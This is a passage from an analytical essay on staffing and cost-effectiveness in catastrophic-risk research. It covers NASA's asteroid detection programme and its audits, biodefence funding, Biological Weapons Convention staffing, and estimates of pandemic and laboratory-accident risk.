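The loss is smaller when research on a catastrophe also reduces everyday harm. Suppose a hospital-safety researcher who prevents 40 deaths moves to biodefence, where their discoveries also prevent 25 deaths from ordinary infections. The move then results in 15 more deaths from ordinary causes instead of 40. In the earlier example, where a loss of 40 lives justified 3,600 researchers, a loss of 15 would justify about 9,600.

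NIAID relied heavily on this reply in 2005, arguing that dangerous and ordinary bacteria share many biological processes, so a drug for one might work on the other. Biodefence money also paid for research on tuberculosis, influenza and food poisoning. Between 2000 and 2004, NIAID's spending on tuberculosis rose by 105% and its spending on *Shigella*, which causes dysentery, by 560%. But the NIH's whole budget was growing quickly in those years, and NIAID attributed the rise for tuberculosis partly to that growth.

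The microbiologists accepted part of this argument, since they wanted the NIH to count basic microbiology as biodefence. Both sides thought the same research could serve both purposes, but they disagreed about whether to start with the bioweapons agents and hope for wider benefits, or with basic biology and hope for better defences. A funder could test a claim of double benefit by asking whether a health agency with no interest in bioterrorism would share the cost. The agency might help fund a drug that works against many kinds of bacteria, but probably not an anthrax vaccine.

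People make similar claims about AI. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that we should generally assume concern about one danger doesn't reduce concern about another, while acknowledging that it sometimes does. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But people can care about two problems without any single project helping with both. An engineer who learns to detect when an AI system is deceiving its users may reduce fraud now and the risk of losing control of AI later. One who spends the year removing bias from recruitment software has probably done little to reduce the risk of losing control, so a funder who wants progress on both problems will have to hire two people.

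## Asteroid defence: a small staff and a measurable risk

For most catastrophic risks, nobody has measured how much research achieves. Asteroids are the main exception. Astronomers can count the objects that might hit Earth, calculate where each one is going and estimate how many they have still to find. American auditors have also examined the budgets and staff.

### Estimating the chance of an impact

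Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets that come close to the Earth's orbit. Astronomers estimate how many there are of each size by counting those in one part of the sky and scaling up. They then multiply that number by the average chance that one such object hits the Earth in a year to get the frequency of impacts. The table uses NASA's intervals between impacts, as reported in *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014), and the chances per century are calculated from them. That report is an audit by NASA OIG, the office that criticised the agency's staffing in 2025.

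| Diameter | Average interval between impacts | Chance in a century | Scale of the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30 m | 250–500 years | 18–33% | Local |
| Over 140 m | 5,000 years | 2% | Regional |
| Over 600 m | 70,000 years | 0.14% | Low global effect |
| Over 1 km | 1 million years | 0.01% | Medium global effect |
| Over 10 km | 100 million years | 0.0001% | Extinction |

An undiscovered object carries the average chance for its size. Once astronomers find it, they can calculate its path for about a century ahead, and if the path misses the Earth, its share of the risk falls almost to zero. If c is the share of objects found, T is the average interval, and none of the known objects is on a collision course, the chance of an impact over t years is about

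(1 − c) × t / T

By July 2014 astronomers had found 862 objects about 1 km or more across, which NASA thought was 95% of the total. None of these is expected to hit Earth within a century, so the search cut the estimated chance of such an impact from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 200,000.

The estimated chance that a newly discovered asteroid will hit the Earth can rise before it falls. In January 2025 the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit on 22 December 2032 rose above 1%, the level at which NASA has to notify other agencies. Astronomers know a newly discovered asteroid's orbit only roughly, so its possible positions on a future date cover a wide band. If the Earth fills 1% of the band, and more observations halve the band's length with the Earth still inside it, the chance doubles to 2%. Further observations usually leave the Earth outside the band, as they did for 2024 YR4 in February.

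Searching for asteroids saves lives only in the unlikely case that one is on course to hit Earth and people can deflect it or move out of its path. NASA changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into it, but has not tried any other method, and deflecting an object more than a few hundred metres across would take enormous energy. The calculations below assume that warning always saves everyone, so they give an upper limit on what the search could have achieved.

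### From the largest objects to the smaller ones

In 1992 a NASA workshop concluded that objects over 1 km across were the greatest hazard and that a survey could find most of them within a decade. A committee of the House of Representatives asked for a catalogue of these objects in 1994, and NASA set up an office to coordinate the work in 1998. The programme did most of its early work from fiscal 2002 to 2009 on $4 million a year, which paid for fewer than 20 projects. Its budget reached $20 million in 2011 and $40 million in 2014. NASA spent about $100 million on the programme from 1998 to 2014.

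In a 2005 law, Congress set NASA the harder target of finding 90% of the objects over 140 metres by 2020. By April 2025 the agency had found about 45%, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General.

The first audit put the share of these objects known in 2014 at about 10%, and the second put it at 24%. The rate of discovery fits the higher figure. Surveys found nearly 500 of the objects in 2014 and about 400 in 2024, or roughly 4,800 over the whole period. If those raised the share from 10% to 45%, there would be about 14,000 in all, and astronomers would have known of about 1,400 in 2014. But NASA had already listed 1,492 in a narrower category, objects over about 150 metres that came especially close to the Earth's orbit. If the share instead rose from 24% to 45%, there are about 23,000 in all.

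At two percentage points a year, the search would reach 90% around 2048. If the telescopes find a constant share of the remaining objects each year, it would take until about 2081. Ground-based telescopes are also poor at detecting dark asteroids and can hardly see any that approach from the direction of the Sun. NASA is therefore building NEO Surveyor, a $1.6 billion space telescope that detects asteroids by their heat. It should find two-thirds of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres within five years of launch, and the goal is 90% within twelve years.

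### What each step removed from the risk

To compare the steps, we assume that an object over 1 km would kill a billion people and that an object in the 140-metre search would kill 100,000 on average. For the table, we also assume that the ground search has cost about $40 million a year since 2014, that it will have found 51% of the objects over 140 metres when NEO Surveyor launches in 2028, and that the telescope will raise this to 90%.

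| Step | Cost | Share of objects located | Chance that one of them would hit within a century | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 km, 1998–2014 | $100 million | 95% | 1 in 10,500 | $1,050 |
| Over 140 m, 2014–2025 | $420 million | 21% | 1 in 240 | $1 million |
| Over 140 m, NEO Surveyor | $1.6 billion | 39% | 1 in 130 | $2 million |

The first row counts all the money spent up to 2014 as spending on large objects, although some of it went on smaller ones. On the other hand, astronomers already knew of some of the large objects in 1998. Neither correction would close a thousandfold gap between the first step and the second. Chevalier's average of $750,000 per life is therefore a poor guide to what the first dollar or the next one achieves.

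Returns look much better when measured by objects found than by lives saved. Total spending was about $100 million when NASA had found 24% of the objects over 140 metres and about $520 million when it had found 45%. Spending would reach about $2.7 billion at 90%, including the continuing ground search. Spending rises roughly fivefold each time, so logarithmic returns would give equal gains. The first increase added 21 percentage points, and the second would add 45 because it pays for a better kind of telescope. The returns in lives fall steeply because the objects still missing would do far less damage than the ones found first.

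Even this risk is less well measured than it looks. There are about 907 objects over 1 km, so if one hits Earth every million years, as NASA estimates, each has a 1 in 907 million chance of hitting in a given year. The same calculation gives each object over 140 metres a 1 in 115 million chance. Size has little effect on an asteroid's orbit, so the two chances should be similar, and at least one of NASA's intervals is probably wrong. If 1 in 907 million is right for both sizes, the costs per life in the last two rows rise to about $8 million and $16 million. If 1 in 115 million is right for both, the cost per life in the first row falls to about $130.

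The last row also counts in full the objects that other telescopes would eventually find. If they would find the same objects 20 years later on average, NEO Surveyor provides 20 years of extra warning instead of a century, and each expected life saved costs about $10 million, roughly the official value of a statistical life. An average toll of a million deaths would lower the cost to $1 million. The search for the largest objects was clearly worth the money under any of these assumptions, but the case for the telescope depends on which of them are right.

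### Fourteen cents per life

Thorstad reports a far lower estimate for the earliest work, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill. They put the expected cost of the 1980s and 1990s efforts to detect dangerous asteroids at 14 cents per life saved.

At that price, $100 million would save 714 million lives in expectation. But even if every impact by an object over 1 km killed all 8 billion people alive today, finding 95% of these objects would save only 760,000 lives in expectation over a century, at about $130 each. NASA expects extinction only from objects over 10 km, which are a hundred times rarer. Finding 95% of those would save 7,600 lives in expectation among people alive today, at about $13,000 each.

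An estimate of 14 cents must therefore include future generations. For objects over 10 km, it requires about 750 trillion future lives, equivalent to 5.5 million years of a steady population of 11 billion with 80-year lifespans. The work of the 1980s and 1990s cost less than $100 million, but even at a tenth of that, the estimate would require humanity to survive another 550,000 years.

In Thorstad's model, a 20% risk of extinction every century leaves an expected future of only four more centuries, or about 55 billion lives, although a much longer future is possible. The search for objects over 10 km would then cost about $1,700 per life, which is 12,000 times the published estimate of 14 cents but less than half the $4,000 that Kosonen's figures imply for saving a life with bed nets. Thorstad also notes that many other objections to this kind of work, such as those based on risk aversion,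 are hard to sustain when the price is 14 cents. Correcting the price makes those objections more relevant, but doesn't make the search a bad investment.

### How many people do the work

The one full-time civil servant in May 2025 and the single programme executive in 2014 were both managers, so neither figure includes the people who look for asteroids.

In 2014 six people worked at the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects observations worldwide. Six more worked at an office in NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California, which calculates the orbits and the chances of impact. NASA also paid for survey teams in Arizona, Hawaii and elsewhere. By 2025 the manager at NASA headquarters had help from one contractor and from part-time staff equivalent to about three full-time jobs.

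The auditors did not count the whole workforce, but the budget gives a rough idea of its size. The asteroid office had $135.5 million in fiscal 2023, of which the NEO Surveyor telescope received $90 million. If one FTE costs between $250,000 and $500,000 a year, including equipment, the money supported between 270 and 540 FTEs. About 180 to 360 were building the telescope, and 90 to 180 were searching, tracking, calculating orbits and studying defences. The true numbers may be lower, since telescopes and spacecraft need a lot of hardware. The estimate also leaves out people NASA doesn't pay, such as many of those in the International Asteroid Warning Network, which has more than 70 members in about 30 countries.

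The right comparison for the 1,100 people in AI safety is therefore the several hundred in asteroid defence. The figure of one still matters because that person had to manage the rest.

### What the shortage of managers did

NASA's Office of Inspector General reported in 2014 that the programme executive oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards with no dedicated staff. He recommended which proposals to fund and then monitored the work himself, and said his superiors had always followed his recommendations. The auditors found no fraud, but thought the arrangement made fraud and mistakes more likely.

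They did find some of the executive's decisions poor. He gave a survey called LINEAR $6.5 million over five years although its ability to detect asteroids had fallen steeply. He issued three awards worth more than $21 million as grants, although contracts would have given NASA more control. He explained that the formal process for contracts was difficult without staff. NASA's lawyers disagreed about whether one of the recipients needed a contract. The Minor Planet Center had no emergency generator, and the terms of its grant gave the executive little power to address this. He also had no formal agreements with the Department of Defense or the National Science Foundation, though such agreements might have given his programme the use of more telescopes.

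The executive thought he needed at least four to six full-time posts. At $500,000 each, four more would have cost $2 million a year, or 5% of the programme's 2014 budget. The new staff would have made up for that cost if they had made the other 95% of the budget just over 5% more productive. LINEAR received $1.2 million in 2013, so redirecting that one award to a better survey could have justified two of the posts. One more manager may well have been worth more than one more astronomer. Muehlhauser makes a similar argument about grantmakers in AI safety.

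Eleven years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General found much the same situation. Two internal reviews in 2023 had recommended changes, but officials said neither had affected staffing or funding. NASA never released one of them because its authors expected resistance from senior managers. Some offices did not know they had tasks under the agency's asteroid plan. Among the observatories, one survey in Hawaii needed to replace two old cameras, and one in Arizona expected many of its staff to retire soon but could not use its grants to train successors.

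It is harder to show that the shortage of managers left more asteroids undiscovered. During the same years, the office set up a warning procedure, signed agreements with four federal agencies and oversaw the successful deflection test. NASA missed the 2020 deadline mainly because it lacked money. In fiscal 2023, for example, NEO Surveyor needed $174 million and received $90 million. The auditors blame funding constraints for raising its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delaying its launch from 2026 to 2028. More managers could not have built the telescope without that money, although they might have argued for it more effectively.

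### Why defence loses to exploration

Six in ten Americans say monitoring dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, and Congress requires the agency by law to do this work. Yet in 2023 asteroid defence received about 8% of the money NASA divided among its four planetary science offices.

According to the auditors, the reason is that an applied programme has to compete inside an organisation built for exploration. NASA's science directorate usually chooses missions for what they will teach researchers about the solar system, and it relies on surveys every ten years in which scientists agree on their priorities. Asteroid defence did not rank highly in those surveys until the one for 2023 to 2032. NEO Surveyor struggled to get selected because many scientists did not value this kind of work, and it had to compete for funds with prominent projects such as the Perseverance rover on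 Mars.

This is the gap Bergstrom and colleagues describe between what researchers gain from a subject and what they add by working on it. A catalogue of 20,000 orbits that all miss the Earth is very useful, but compiling it earns researchers little recognition. Planetary scientists can reasonably prefer to study Mars, so a government that wants the catalogue has to protect a budget for it. The auditors think asteroid defence's position is improving, but they noted that its funding would drop after NEO Surveyor's launch, with no further mission planned.

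### The telescopes in 2026

NEO Surveyor was still on schedule in July 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported a launch date of June 2028 and a cost of $1.595 billion. But the project had little money in reserve, and detector faults and problems at a new test facility had used up some of its spare time. Engineers had also discovered that they might need three observations of an object, instead of two, to track its orbit well enough. In October, NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready.

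The project has lost people as well. JPL, which is building the telescope, cut about 550 jobs, or 11% of its staff, in October 2025. This was its fourth round of layoffs in under two years, according to Gizmodo's *JPL Hit With Another 550 Layoffs as NASA’s Budget Crisis Deepens* (2025). NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA’s Plan to Land on the Moon*, citing GAO's findings, reported that the layoffs affected both NEO Surveyor's leaders and the staff who build its hardware. NASA lost about 4,000 permanent employees in 2025, and teams on 25 of its 36 major projects told GAO that staff cuts had affected their projects. NASA said in February 2026 that it would start hiring again, but the president's budget request for 2027 would cut its funding by more than 20%. Congress largely ignored a similar request for 2026.

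The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile is the other major addition. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy pay for it, and it will survey the southern sky for ten years. By the time it released its first images in June 2025, astronomers had used about ten hours of its observations to find 2,104 new asteroids, including seven near-Earth objects.

The auditors expect a tenfold increase in the number of near-Earth objects detected once both telescopes are working. Each new object needs further observations to establish its orbit, and the main radar that can measure orbits precisely, at Goldstone in California, can observe only 40 to 60 objects a year. Its largest antenna is due to close for two years of maintenance between 2026 and 2028. When discoveries arrive faster than anyone can follow them up, the field gains much more from another person tracking asteroids than from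 another person finding them.

### What carries over to other risks

The search for large asteroids needed few people partly because it can be finished. The number of objects is nearly fixed and they don't adapt to avoid detection, so each discovery brings the search closer to completion. For objects over 1 km, the right number of additional searchers is now close to zero, since surveys for smaller ones will find most of those that remain. Few other dangers involve a task that can be finished. Nobody can list every pathogen that someone might engineer, and an attacker can adapt to new defences. A field working on such a danger may need researchers indefinitely, and can't measure its progress by the share of the work completed.

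The steep fall in returns is more likely to apply to other risks. Asteroid hunters dealt first with the most dangerous objects, which were also the easiest to see, and the expected lives saved per dollar then fell about a thousandfold. The next $1.6 billion therefore needed a justification beyond the success of the first $100 million.

Any field, not just asteroid defence, can have too few people to choose and supervise projects. These people cost little compared with the projects, so a funder should check for this shortage before paying for more researchers. A legal target also doesn't provide the staff or money to meet it. Congress set the 2020 deadline in 2005, but NASA did not commit to paying for the telescope it needed until 2022.

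## Biosecurity: uneven staffing and work that can add to the risk

Biosecurity is the effort to prevent pandemics and the misuse of biology. Some of the people who work on it handle the organisms they want to protect everyone from, so their work can add to the risk, whereas searching for asteroids can't make an impact more likely. Biosecurity workers are also much harder to count than people who search for asteroids. Depending on the definition, the field has a few people or several hundred thousand.

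### Two treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. About 190 countries have joined it. Its only permanent staff are the four people in the Implementation Support Unit in Geneva, who prepare meetings, collect members' annual reports and help governments that want to join or to write national laws. Chemical weapons have their own treaty and a much larger body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

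| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent posts | 4 | 471 |
| Posts in inspection teams | 0 | 103 |
| Annual budget | Just over $2.1 million | €82.9 million |
| Industry inspections planned for 2026 | 0 | 210 |

The biological figures come from a background paper by the BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) and the booklet *Biological Weapons Convention*. The chemical figures come from the OPCW's draft budget for 2025 (OPCW, 2024) and the budget its members adopted for 2026 (OPCW, 2025). Of the 471 posts, 230 are in administration, security, translation and other support, so the right figure depends on which posts one wants to count.

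The staffing differs because the treaties require different work. Countries that join the chemical treaty must declare their stockpiles, let the OPCW verify that they destroy them, and open chemical plants to inspectors. The biological treaty also bans weapons, but it has no inspections and no organisation to carry them out. In the 1990s its members negotiated a protocol that would have added both. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft because it thought inspections would miss violations and could expose commercial and military secrets. Biological weapons are also easier to hide, since a laboratory can grow a small sample into a large stock with equipment that is also used to make vaccines.

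Hiring 100 biological inspectors today would therefore achieve little, because no country would have to let them in. A few more people in the support unit could still help more members file the annual reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, which 113 countries filed in a record year. But members have not always paid even for the existing staff. In 2017, when the unit had three people, unpaid dues threatened to close it, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017).

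Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, suggested increasing the number of people who work on biological weapons by several orders of magnitude. They expected this to cost much less than strengthening the world's health systems, which the World Bank had priced at $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. At the time, the three-person unit cost just under $1 million a year. At that rate, 300 people would cost about $100 million a year and 3,000 about $1 billion, so the comparison is convincing for a hundredfold increase but less so for a thousandfold one.

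### The talks in 2026

In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposes increasing the support unit to seven people and creating two new bodies, one to review scientific developments and one to help members use biology peacefully. It also proposes another working group, on verification, which could consider a permanent organisation. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reports estimates that this first phase would cost two to three times the current budget. That is $4 million to $6 million a year, enough for 8 to 13 researchers at $500,000 each.

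The group works by consensus, so a single country can block the report. By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text, at least informally, and had five working days left, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That percentage makes the talks look closer to success than they were, because agreement on a paragraph lapses if the whole report fails, and the remaining text included disputes over export restrictions, who may contribute money and whether the new bodies would also need consensus. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States objected to several passages in August. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a charity that works on weapons of mass destruction, also questioned whether delegates had done enough to finish on time in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep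 Up* (2026).

The last session opened on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the treaty still has no permanent body to assess new science and no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). If the delegates agree, a conference in 2027 still has to approve the report. Real negotiations on verification might begin only after the following conference, in 2032. Even complete success would therefore add only three people in the near term.

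### Who else belongs to the field

Specialists in pandemics that could kill a large part of humanity work mostly at a few university centres, charities and government offices. They probably number in the hundreds, though there is no agreed count. A broader definition includes everyone who works to control infectious disease. State and local health departments in the United States alone employ roughly 200,000 people, although many inspect restaurants or run clinics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a projection that the federal government would spend almost $13 billion on health security in 2017, enough to employ about 26,000 people at $500,000 each.

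The choice of definition affects how valuable a newcomer seems, because on a logarithmic curve that value is inversely proportional to the number of people already in the field. Suppose there are 200 specialists, and 1% of the 200,000 health workers' work also reduces the risk of an extreme pandemic. The field then has the equivalent of 2,200 people, and a newcomer adds an eleventh as much as if only the specialists were counted.

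That correction goes too far for tasks that ordinary health work doesn't cover. Most health departments plan for diseases they have seen before. Few work on detecting an unknown disease before anyone shows symptoms, or on keeping power and water running when most workers are afraid to leave home. Someone who takes on a task like this should count only the people already doing it.

### How probable an extreme pandemic is

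Estimates of the chance that a pandemic ends humanity differ by a factor of almost 20,000:

| Source | Event | Engineered pandemic or biological weapons | Natural pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within a century | 3% | 0.01% |
| Survey at an Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | 0.05% |
| Specialists in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 1% | |
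| Superforecasters in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.01% | |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from past wars and attacks | Extinction within a century | 0.005–0.014% | |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, from risky research | Extinction within a century | 0.00016–0.008% | |

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurately predicting shorter-term events, though nobody has such a record for extinctions.

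The earlier example with logarithmic returns assumed that each doubling of staff removes 1% of the risk and that each researcher could otherwise prevent 40 deaths over the decade. Under those assumptions, if extinction would kill 8 billion people and the risk is spread evenly over the century, Ord's 3% justifies about 8,600 researchers, and the lowest figure in the table justifies fewer than one.

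The disagreement is much smaller for catastrophes that leave most people alive. Forecasters in the tournament also estimated the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters put it at 0.8% and the specialists at 3%. For 800 million deaths, the same assumptions would justify about 300 researchers using the superforecasters' estimate and 1,100 using the specialists'. The effect of each doubling is still invented, but a funder who starts from these estimates doesn't have to decide who is right about extinction.

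### The cost of reducing the risk

Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated the cost of saving a year of life by reducing the risk of extinction. In their model, the world spends $250 billion over a century to bring human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keep them there. They assume this would prevent 20% of the deaths from ordinary biological attacks but remove only 1% of the extinction risk, because anyone who wanted to kill everybody would design a disease to overcome medical defences. The cost per year of life is

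C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost, N the number of such events expected in a century, L the years of life lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk removed. For extinction they set L at 10¹⁶, based on a population of 10 billion that would otherwise last for 1.6 million years.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated N in three ways. The first used the 2008 survey. The second started from an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in American research on potentially pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a global pandemic each year. They doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to cover other countries, then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. The third extrapolated from the numbers killed in past wars and terrorist attacks to an event that kills more than 5 billion people.

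If future generations count in full, the cost per year of life ranges from 12.5 cents to $1,600. These are the figures that Thorstad raised by including other existential risks and limiting the programme's effect to one century. Millett and Snyder-Beattie had already made a different correction, for policymakers who care mainly about the near future, by discounting later costs and benefits:

| Source of the probability | Cost per year of life, discounted at 1% a year | Discounted at 5% a year |
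|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Risky research | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
| Past wars and attacks | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

They treat anything under $100,000 as a reasonable price in a rich country. The programme falls under that limit on the survey's figures but not on the other two. They conclude that near-term benefits alone justify the programme if the risk is above 0.01% a year, but their results put the threshold much lower, at about 0.00026% with the 5% discount rate.

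The probabilities are the weakest part of the model. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call their figure of one in 10,000 somewhat arbitrary and warn that their estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude. For terrorism, they assume one attack a year and use a curve on which every attack kills at least one person. But in the data they cite, only one of 42 bioterrorist incidents killed anyone. Applying the curve only to fatal attacks cuts the estimated risk from terrorism about fortyfold and raises the cost per year of life from $18 to about $750. However, they argue that historical data leave out the main danger, which is that new technology may let many more people build advanced weapons.

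Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model also leaves out natural pandemics that stop short of extinction, though preventing them may be the programme's largest benefit to people alive today. The World Bank expected better health systems to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to World Health Organization (WHO) figures cited in *For the Good of the Globe*. If one pandemic like it would otherwise happen each century, a 20% reduction saves 3 million lives in expectation for $250 billion, or about $83,000 each. Many of the dead were old, but even if each life saved means only ten more years, the cost is about $8,300 per year of life. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of the risk of extinction.

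We can't derive a number of researchers from this, because most of the money would go to clinics, laboratories and veterinary services. But Millett and Snyder-Beattie recommend more research on the size of the risk before anyone commits large sums. When estimates differ by a factor of thousands, a few researchers who could narrow the range might save far more money than they cost.

### Researchers as a source of risk

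Research on dangerous pathogens can increase the risk in several ways. A sample can escape, someone who works with it can steal it, and a published result can help an attacker. A secret defence programme can also convince a rival that it needs weapons of its own. If n researchers remove R(n) from the probability of a catastrophe and add A(n) to it, the net reduction is

R(n) − A(n)

A researcher who adds more than they remove has a negative effect, even if everything they discover is useful.

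In the earlier example, a catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening would kill a billion people, and each doubling of staff removes 1% of the risk. With 1,000 people in the field, the next researcher prevents about 144 expected deaths. Suppose that each researcher also has a 1 in 20 million chance, over the decade, of starting a pandemic that kills a billion people. That adds 50 expected deaths, so the net benefit is 94 deaths prevented. The benefit of adding a researcher falls as the field grows, while the added danger stays the same. Hiring should therefore stop at about 1,600 people instead of 3,600, and beyond about 2,900 each new researcher causes more expected deaths than they prevent.

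At 1,600 people, accidents and thefts in the field add 80,000 expected deaths. A safety specialist who made them 1% less likely would prevent 800 of those deaths, about nine times as many as the next laboratory researcher would. A field can therefore have too many people in one job and too few in another. The cap of 1,600 doesn't apply to people who design ventilation systems or negotiate treaties, since they don't need access to pathogens.

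The added risk is very uncertain. Gryphon Scientific's range implies a 0.02% to 1% chance per decade that an American accident starts a pandemic, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that the firm expected such an outbreak to kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Together these figures give 800 to 800,000 expected deaths per decade. If 1,000 people do this research, each adds between 0.8 and 800 of those deaths, so the work could be fairly safe or do far more harm than good. Scientists have disagreed even more widely. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing the riskiest influenza experiments has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, who ran such a laboratory, replied that a virus would escape from his less than once in 33 billion years.

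Accident records are more reassuring, but they can't settle this dispute. Between 2004 and 2010, American laboratories reported 727 losses or possible releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Eleven laboratory workers became infected, but none died or infected anyone else. However, most of these organisms do not spread easily between people, and a rare accident with one that does could do more harm than decades of minor incidents. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing and infected nine people, one of whom died, before health officials stopped the outbreak.

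The origin of Covid-19 could greatly change the record of deaths from laboratory accidents. Many virologists think that the virus spread to people from animals, while some intelligence agencies lean towards a laboratory accident, mostly with low confidence. If an accident has a 10% chance of being the cause, research accounts for 1.5 million expected deaths in 2020 and 2021, far more than all confirmed laboratory accidents combined.

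### Insiders and secret programmes

The anthrax letters of 2001 are the only fatal case among the 42 bioterrorist incidents. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent them. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Several of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared it unnoticed. The FBI had also spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist. The government later cleared him and paid him millions of dollars to settle a lawsuit.

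If the FBI was right, the only deadly attack in that dataset came from inside the defence programme, and the government responded by giving many more people access to dangerous pathogens. As biodefence funding grew, the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest safety level rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office. The office warned that no agency was responsible for judging how many laboratories the country needed or their combined risk. By 2008, nearly 15,000 people had clearance to handle the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins. Nobody can say exactly how much this number had grown, because the clearance system began only after the attacks. The new background checks also made each person somewhat less risky, so the total risk may not have risen as fast as the number of people.

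Suppose each of the 15,000 has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack each year. The chance of at least one attack is then about 1.5% a year, or 14% over a decade. An attack like the one in 2001 would still kill far fewer people than a good research programme could save. The risk becomes alarming only for the much smaller number of people who work with a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

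A simple headcount can be badly misleading, as the largest biological weapons programme in history shows. The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and was one of the three countries that officially look after it, but then secretly expanded its weapons work through Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Ken Alibek, a deputy director who moved to the United States in 1992, said that more than 30,000 people worked there at its peak in the late 1980s. On paper, many of them would have counted as vaccine researchers or infectious disease specialists.

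The Soviet programme had accidents too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat until 1992. Soviet officials also suspected that the United States was still making biological weapons in secret after renouncing them in 1969. Without inspections, neither side had a good way to check its suspicions, though inspectors might not have found everything. A government that hires thousands of biodefence researchers today can create the same doubts, and may make its rivals more afraid unless it lets outsiders see what the researchers do.

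### What earlier research was worth in the pandemic

Vaccines provide the strongest evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic that work done before a disaster helps during one. The first volunteer received Moderna's mRNA vaccine in March 2020, about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and regulators authorised the first mRNA vaccines that December. Developers could move this fast because scientists had already spent decades on the underlying technology and years on related viruses.

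A study led by Oliver Watson of Imperial College London estimated, based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths, that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year, including those prevented by slowing the spread of the virus. A later analysis led by John Ioannidis of Stanford estimated that they prevented 2.5 million through 2024. A 2023 study in the *BMJ* by Hussain Lalani and colleagues found that before the pandemic the US government had invested at least $337 million in research that led to the mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna makes. If this research deserves credit for a tenth of the lower estimate, it saved 250,000 lives at about $1,350 each.

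However, that calculation includes only a line of research that succeeded. Nobody knew in advance which projects would matter, so a fair test should include those that never found a use. If NIAID's biodefence budget had stayed near its 2005 level of about $1.6 billion a year until 2019, it would have totalled $24 billion, or $96,000 for each of the same 250,000 lives. That is still less than a hundredth of the usual American value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, the whole programme would have justified its cost by saving only 2,400 people, about 0.1% of the lower estimate, although most of the people vaccines saved were not Americans.

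The earlier research and the later spending were both necessary to save lives, so the credit has to be divided between them. Lalani and colleagues found that the government spent more than $31 billion on mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, mostly to buy doses.

Planning has a less impressive record. In 2019 the Global Health Security Index, which NTI helped to produce, ranked the United States as the best prepared of 195 countries, but the country then had one of the highest COVID-19 death rates among rich countries. A large study in *The Lancet* found that such scores didn't predict infections or deaths, while trust in government and in other people was associated with fewer infections. A later study found a benefit from preparedness after correcting for age and undercounted deaths. Plans may well help, but a government can have good ones and fail to follow them. Another planner may therefore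 contribute less than another vaccine researcher or someone who can persuade a minister to act.

### Hiring in a crisis and cutting afterwards

State and local health departments in the United States were already short of staff when Covid-19 arrived. An investigation by KHN and the Associated Press found that they had lost at least 38,000 jobs since the 2008 recession. They then hired quickly, and NPR surveys counted about 11,000 contact tracers, who find and warn people exposed to an infection, in April 2020 and more than 50,000 by October. By then the virus was spreading too widely in many places for tracers to keep up. Most of the tracing jobs were temporary, and nearly half the permanent staff of state and local health agencies left between 2017 and 2021.

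Scientists moved quickly too, but a 2025 study in *Nature* by Ryan Hill and colleagues found that papers have less influence the further they are from their authors' earlier work, and that this held for research on Covid-19. Emergency hiring is therefore a poor replacement for people who already know the subject.

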